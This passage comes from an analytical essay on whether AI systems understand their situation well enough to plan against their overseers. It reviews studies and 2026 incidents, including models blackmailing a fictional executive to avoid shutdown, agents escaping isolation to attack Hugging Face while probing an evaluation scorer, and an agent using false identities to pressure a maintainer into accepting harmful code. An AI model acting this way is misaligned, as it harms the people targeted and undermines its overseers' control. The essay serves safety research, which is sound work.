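The instruction to answer "J" is the weakest part of this evidence. Centaur was meant to predict the participant's choices, so if the record showed the participant choosing other letters, a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it made some use of what Liu and Ding removed. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers makes a different criticism. His team found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

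A planner dealing with a particular operator needs a model of how that person differs from others. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can capture such differences by giving a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, to create a "digital twin" of that person. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies. On a seven-point scale, the twins' average error would be 1.51 points, compared with 1.52 for a model given only basic facts such as age, sex and income, 1.60 for one given no information about the person, and 2.23 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

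Earlier work had seemed much more promising. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) recounts a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then used language models to reproduce their answers to a large social survey. The models were 85% as accurate as the people were when they repeated the survey two weeks later. But much of a high score like this may come from general patterns in how people answer. If nearly everyone in a country trusts doctors more than politicians, a model that predicts this answer for everyone will usually be right without using any information about the individual.

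### Predicting what an intervention will do

Carlsmith's clause concerns the consequences of actions, so experiments test it better than surveys do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated people may give realistic answers to ordinary questions while the simulation gets the effect of a message wrong, sometimes even its direction.

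Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments that measured 469 effects in representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants and compared its answers across conditions. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained strongly correlated with the results of studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. GPT-4 predicted well which treatments would work better, but it overestimated their effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. A planner that made the same error would often choose the right message but overestimate how much it would achieve.

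*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) tested newer models on economic studies whose results first appeared after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects in 21 papers using only the registered plans. Its average squared error was 47% lower than that of always forecasting no effect, and 39% lower than that of forecasting the average effect in the other papers. It exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4 did. A line fitted to its forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal.

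Almost all of these studies were randomised trials, so the forecasts were about what happens when someone imposes a change. The server planner needed forecasts of this kind, not the misleading percentages in its logs. However, Vivalt's benchmarks are statistical, so they don't show whether Astra forecasts better than human experts. The researchers who ran the trials had also already devised and described the interventions, whereas a planner would have to devise its own. Longer descriptions went with more accurate forecasts.

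### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it:

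| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. AI also did better in another experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

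These results are weaker evidence that AI understands people than they may seem. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A system can therefore persuade people by saying a lot to everyone, without working out what would move a particular listener. The researchers had also told the AI which strategy to use.

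Even so, the limited AI tied with coached champions, so it knows enough about people to equal some of the best human persuaders at their own pace. But five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A plan that depended on permanently changing someone's mind would need more than one conversation.

### Forecasting elections, laws and markets

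Institutions are harder to experiment on, so the best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which entrants give probabilities for events whose outcomes are still unknown. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

AI reached two milestones sooner than that projection might suggest. An analysis in July by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. One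 question was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres.

A single tournament win is limited evidence, since luck helps decide who finishes first among hundreds of competitors. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. The forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. In one case, an agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. These systems therefore get part of their knowledge of institutions from tools and current sources, and what they can predict depends on their access to them, as it does for an agent that calls a simulator.

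Forecasting tournaments usually test predictions of what will happen, whereas a planner has to predict what *would* happen if it took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies such conditional forecasting as an open problem. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In late 2026, experts at the institute thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

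Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead an agent, as the logs misled the server planner. If a company usually publishes a safety audit only when it is already in trouble, investigations may be more common after audits even if publishing an audit makes an investigation less likely.

### Knowing what it is and whether it is being tested

The Situational Awareness Dataset, published in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions that test what language models know about themselves. They cover facts about the model, predictions of its own behaviour, and whether a message came from a test or an ordinary user. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. All of these models are now more than two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

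In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be an evaluation. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the evaluation higher 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Both models and people recognised tests more accurately when an AI agent carried out a task than when it only chatted.

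A system that can recognise a test when asked may not take the test into account when it acts. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers more direct evidence. In about 13% of conversations from an automated audit, the model said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Like the edits to Othello-GPT, this suggests that information inside the model influences its behaviour, though the suppression may also have disturbed other things.

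An agent may also start with little knowledge of its situation and find out more before it makes a plan. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what it could reach. AISI had tried to hide where the agent was running, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

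Anthropic's 2025 study of *agentic misalignment* tested whether models would use such knowledge against the people in charge of them. In its best-known scenario, a model managed email for an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Systems from every major developer in the study showed some willingness to do harm, including by blackmail. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

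To write the threat, a model had to connect the shutdown with its own task, and the affair with what the executive would want to hide. The planner with the narrow model lacked this kind of knowledge. But the models didn't have to discover much of it, because the researchers had placed the relevant facts close together in a small set of emails. Anthropic acknowledged that this might have made blackmail unusually obvious, as a gun on the wall in a play suggests that someone will fire it. A model only continuing a familiar kind of story might also have written a threat.

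In the study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This fits a system that changes its plan according to what it believes about its situation. However, the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. A model might also say it is in a test to explain why it is declining to act.

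Later in 2025, Francesca Gomez reused the blackmail scenario with ten models and varied the alternatives to blackmail. Without any safeguards, the models used blackmail 39% of the time on average. When they could report the problem through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. The models responded to the change in their options as a planner would, but a model that merely imitates employees might respond the same way to a reminder that a proper procedure exists, since employees in most documents use one.

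### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that faults in the evaluation made impossible. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

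The agents knew a good deal about their situation. They knew that they were in an evaluation and that software would score them, and they had read a paper about its design. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But they mistakenly believed that the scorer would examine how they had obtained an answer and reject any obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

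This mistake is the best evidence in any of these cases that a model of the situation shaped a plan. As with the traveller at the wrong airport, the evidence comes from behaviour that fits a false belief. An observer who assumed that the agents' beliefs were accurate would have expected them to submit their answers and stop, but they kept investigating the scorer, as someone who knew their actual beliefs would have expected.

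Imitation of human writing could explain the tone of the messages, and perhaps the way the agents organised themselves into teams. It less easily explains why they spent days working on an obstacle that existed only because of a specific false belief about this scorer. The number of agents involved is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read one another's messages and many may have adopted both the belief and the plan without working out either. The record was also so large that METR had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of it.

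### A false reviewer and a sceptical maintainer

AISI found a different kind of social knowledge in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the attempts, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve harmful code. A person recognised the danger and refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

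The agent's behaviour implies that it knew how such projects work, including that a maintainer decides what to accept and may trust a second opinion. A summary of its reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical paper, shows that it considered how to make a message from one false identity look independent of another. This meant predicting what readers would believe, and the agent acted in line with that prediction. Cicero also chose messages to suit its plans for other people, but only within a board game.

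The same agent seems to have been badly mistaken about its situation. According to the technical paper, it chose a project that it wrongly thought was connected with the challenge. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and calls the evidence mixed. If the agent believed the maintainer was part of an exercise, it had a reasonably good model of how people judge messages but a poor model of who was receiving them.

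Imitation could explain more here than in the Hugging Face case. People have written a lot about deceiving others online, and a model could reproduce a common scheme without comparing it with alternatives. The written reasoning suggests planning, but a model can also learn to write reasoning that accompanies an action without causing it. To distinguish imitation from planning, researchers could rerun the situation in a closed copy, tell the agent that the maintainer ignores other reviewers, and see whether it still invents a reviewer.

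Experts disagree about what the incident shows. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares it to the unexpected shortcuts that machine-learning systems have long found. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Both descriptions could fit an agent that plans and wants nothing beyond completing its task. AISI says that the agent acted to complete its assigned task.

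### Could they answer Carlsmith's two questions?

None of these studies asked a system Carlsmith's questions about having more computing power and resisting shutdown, and then compared its answers with what happened.

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to answering the question about computing power. One agent assigned work to many others, and together they achieved results that none could have achieved alone. The first agent in effect gained the use of much more computation than its own and directed it towards its goal. This suggests that it could foresee some of the benefit of more resources, at least within a single project lasting a few days. The incident doesn't show how well the agent could predict what it would gain from a larger computer, or what OpenAI would do when it noticed the activity.

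The main evidence on shutdown is the blackmail study. The models predicted that a threat might save them, but the executive was fictional, so nobody could find out whether they were right. In the two incidents from 2026, the agents seem to have been trying to pass or complete a test, not to avoid shutdown.

Carlsmith asks only for answers about as good as a person's, and most people know little about how an AI company would respond to an agent that resisted shutdown. Systems that match superforecasters on public events and approximately predict the results of economic trials can probably describe the company's likely response as well as an ordinary person can. In the incidents, agents also acted on beliefs about scorers and reviewers. It is therefore reasonable to think that the strongest current systems have some strategic awareness, though it is least certain how accurately they understand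 their own position.

Researchers could reduce that uncertainty without giving an agent any opportunity to do harm. Before submitting an ordinary code change, for example, an agent could record the probability that the reviewer will accept it, and how that probability would change if the agent added tests or a longer explanation. Researchers could then pick at random which version the agent submits, and use a few thousand such forecasts to measure how well it predicts people's responses to its own actions. Asking colleagues to make the same forecasts would provide a human baseline.

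## Can danger be reduced by keeping the model narrow?

In the off-switch example, the planner whose model covered only its task left the switch alone. Some researchers have proposed deliberately keeping people, institutions or the AI itself out of the model to get the same result. Others would keep the model broad and remove the planning, or make the model explicit and accurate enough for engineers to check plans against it.

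These proposals conflict. A system that knows nothing about people can't easily deceive them, but it also can't warn them that another system's plan is deceptive, because giving that warning requires knowing a good deal about how to deceive.

### Leaving out minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, suggested a "behaviorist genie". A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, this one could learn as much as it needed about physical objects and technology, but could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. Arbital compares it to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads.

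An AI with only a crude model of its programmers would have difficulty manipulating them. If its model of its own mind were also crude, it would have more trouble improving itself. It would also never simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation to have a mind.

To enforce the restriction, designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human, including when it modelled any of the many things that humans partly affect. For example, an AI that designs a bridge has to predict traffic, and as its forecasts improve, they will start to reflect how drivers respond to signs, tolls and one another.

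Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI", one of the designs in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), would avoid some of the danger by training a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Checking is the harder part because a search can miss a model that is there, as the first probes of Othello-GPT showed, so finding no model of people is weak evidence that the system lacks one.

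Leaving people out of the model also rules out many other safety methods. Kumar and Garrabrant, who examined the case for avoiding human models in 2019, noted that much safety research relies on an AI learning what people value from what they say, do and approve of. Ordinary supervision also makes it hard to leave people out, because an AI that people correct every day keeps getting evidence about what they notice.

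A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that developers would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thinks that if an AI becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something must already be deeply wrong with it. The off-switch example supports the second point, since the planner that disabled the switch had the same objective as the one that didn't. Keeping the model narrow doesn't correct a bad objective, so the protection lasts only while the model stays narrow.

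AlphaGo shows that a system can be superhuman in one domain and know nothing about people, but it is a weak test of narrowness because Go positions contain no information about people. A better test would be to train a system only on science, confirm that it makes useful discoveries, and then measure how much information about people it needs before it can predict an operator's behaviour. If ten pages of email were enough, restricting the training data would offer little protection.

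### Narrow jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent. He expected a growing collection of services instead, each doing a particular kind of work. Agents would be one product among others, and AI progress wouldn't depend on them (EA Forum, *Comprehensive AI Services*).

Translation, Drexler's example of a safe service, shows that a narrow job can require a broad model. To translate a joke or a diplomatic apology well, a system has to predict how readers will take it. A translator is fairly safe because it uses these predictions only to choose words that match the original.

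Carlsmith sees benefits in specialisation. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised tools can also be better at their jobs, as a good camera is better than the one in a phone.

A company might prefer one AI assistant to separate systems for email, scheduling and travel, just as people carry phones because one device is cheaper and more convenient than six. Carlsmith adds that some tasks, such as designing a good railway system, offer too little data to train a specialized AI, so developers may have to start with a general one. A specialized AI can also be dangerous within its specialty, for example if it is good at breaking into computers and copying itself. And services that don't plan individually can plan when combined, like the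 parts of Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that training on large amounts of internet text seems "ill-suited to limiting" a system's understanding of its strategic situation. Developers could respond by changing the text. The best evidence on how well this works comes from biology and medicine.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored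 the harmless ones. This filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about relevant but harmless biology. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the standard version, where guessing would give 25%. But always choosing the longest answer would have given 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues also prepared versions without such clues. When the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models' other knowledge was largely intact, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post mentions slight losses on a general test with the strictest filter.

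O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the models had learned it. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined attacker, but suggest that good training material may be harder to get than computing time.

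In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

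Filtering worked much less well when the models could look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of text on the forbidden subject prevented this. However, no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages.

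O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could usually find it without the model. That is some reassurance about human misuse, but not about what the agent itself will do with the information. An agent that regularly searches the web has a world model that includes much of what is on the web, even if its developers left that information out of training.

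### Could a filter remove strategic awareness?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Viral genetics fits that description, but most of what a planner needs to know about power does not. A history of a coup, a novel about an office and an email about a broken boiler can all teach a model that people shut down things they distrust. Removing all such documents would leave very little to train on.

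A filter that can remove such a widespread idea could also remove political ones. *Position* (2026) warns that AI safety researchers are unintentionally developing tools for censors. Filters that use language models can remove abstract viewpoints as well as specific facts, and someone who filters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

Another difficulty, according to Carlsmith, is that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important information from something that seems unrelated. In a small example from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning.

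That model already knew about Paris and only had to work out which city the numbers referred to. A model that had never read about human institutions would have much less to build on. But even a little information that slips through the filtering of training data may matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

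*LittleLearner* (2026) offers a more careful way to study this. It trains a five-billion-parameter model using only primary-school knowledge, along with an unfiltered model for comparison. This makes it possible to test whether worked examples and further training give the restricted model new abilities or only bring out what it already has. For strategic awareness, the equivalent would be to train a model on text that never mentions AI developers, then see how quickly it worked out that it had a developer.

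### Filtering what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closest to that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from a model's training text, including stories about evil computers such as HAL 9000. The filtering affected about 9% of the data. They trained other models on the unfiltered text, with or without millions of artificial documents about AIs that behaved badly or well.

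The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. The bad action usually offered an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. "Article" questions covered the same situations as the artificial documents, and "textbook" questions didn't:

| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
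| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful option and rejected it. The safest model had therefore been trained on more text about rogue behaviour than the filtered one, which counts against trying to make AI safe by limiting what it knows. After further training to turn the models from text predictors into assistants, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still made the bad choice only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

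The experiment measured what small models chose in short written scenarios. It didn't test whether the filtered model knew less about its own situation, and the filter was designed to keep basic facts about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might still want to remove specific material, such as detailed discussions of how they monitor a model's written reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research on whether situational awareness can be prevented is still at an early stage.

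Researchers could check whether such a filter works by comparing how well filtered and unfiltered models recognise when they are being tested, first without tools and then with a web browser and ordinary files. The second comparison matters more because an agent can learn about its situation as it works, as the one in AISI's sandbox did.

### A broad model that doesn't plan

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes a "Scientist AI" with a world model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely, and to judge whether another AI's proposed action was dangerous. To judge this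 well, it would need to know a lot about people and institutions.

In terms of Carlsmith's two-part picture, a Scientist AI would have the model but wouldn't use it to select actions. Someone else could easily add the missing part:

1. Ask a language model for a hundred ways to finish a task.
2. Ask the Scientist AI how likely each one is to succeed if someone carries it out.
3. Carry out the one with the highest probability.

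If the list included a plan to disable an off-switch, and an accurate predictor gave that plan the best chance of success, the program would disable the switch. Designers can't prevent this by stopping the predictor from forecasting the effects of actions, because it needs those forecasts to evaluate other systems' plans. A careful user could also ask the predictor how likely each plan is to harm or deceive anyone, and reject the dangerous ones. The system's safety would then depend on the people who use the predictor, which could be at least as serious a problem as an AI that seeks power by itself.

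Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a bank's customers will panic if a published forecast puts its chance of failure above 50%. The bank fails 95% of the time if they panic and 10% of the time otherwise, so forecasts of 10% and 95% would both prove accurate. But the average squared error is 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.0475 for the second. Training the system to minimise this error on the results of published forecasts would therefore reward it for causing the panic, even though its developers asked only for accuracy.

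Bengio and colleagues propose two precautions. One is to fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world. If the bank's records are already complete, the system can't improve its score by making forecasts that change them. The other is to restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the bank's case, the system would answer 10%.

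The drawback is that a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it may be wrong once people do. If drivers read that a bridge will be congested, many will take another route, so someone still has to predict the effect of publishing the forecast.

The 2025 paper argues for this design but doesn't test it. Current language models forecast the results of economic trials fairly well, but developers also use such models as agents, so their accuracy doesn't show that a system can predict this well without planning. Carlsmith points out that prediction may benefit from planning, for instance about which data to gather. A useful test would be to ask a system what will happen if nobody sees its answer, while varying what it is told about who will actually see it. If its forecasts moved towards whichever answer would have the greatest effect on those readers, the precautions would have failed.

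### Checking plans against an explicit model

David Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that people can use to prove things about an AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe systems with three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its environment.
- A *safety specification* states what must or must not happen.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee, which may be a probability, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

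For a warehouse robot, the specification might be that it never lifts a load within a metre of a person. The model can't predict exactly where a worker will walk, but it can allow for every place the worker could reach in the next second. A plan that passes the check is then safe wherever the worker goes. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution where it is feasible, but in a crowded warehouse almost every plan might fail the check.

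The model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every possible effect relevant to the specification. The robot's model can leave out what workers think. But if the specification forbids an AI to mislead its operators, the model has to include what operators believe and how messages change those beliefs. So the guarantees that would do most to address Carlsmith's argument require the knowledge that a behaviorist genie lacks. The AI can also use this model to plan unless developers withhold it.

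A proof also doesn't account for errors in the model. Suppose that, at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is within 0.001 of the true one. If the verifier proves that a 100-step plan has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm in the model, the true chance could be nearly 10%, because these errors can add up. Engineers can allow for this if they know how large the errors are, but an error bound from ordinary operation may not hold when an AI tries something new.

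Some of the necessary methods exist. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which researchers learned world models with measurable error, improved policies with safety guarantees, and converted learned representations into symbols that a verifier can reason about. It presents combining these methods in one agent as a goal for future research. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through a system's observations, memory, planning or later updates.

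A convincing demonstration would compare the promised rate of harm with the actual rate over a long period, in a place where things happen that the designers didn't expect. A warehouse would be a reasonable place to start. Doing the same for an AI that deals with a company's staff would be much harder, because digital twins capture very little of what distinguishes one person from another. A verifier relying on them would have to allow for almost any reaction.
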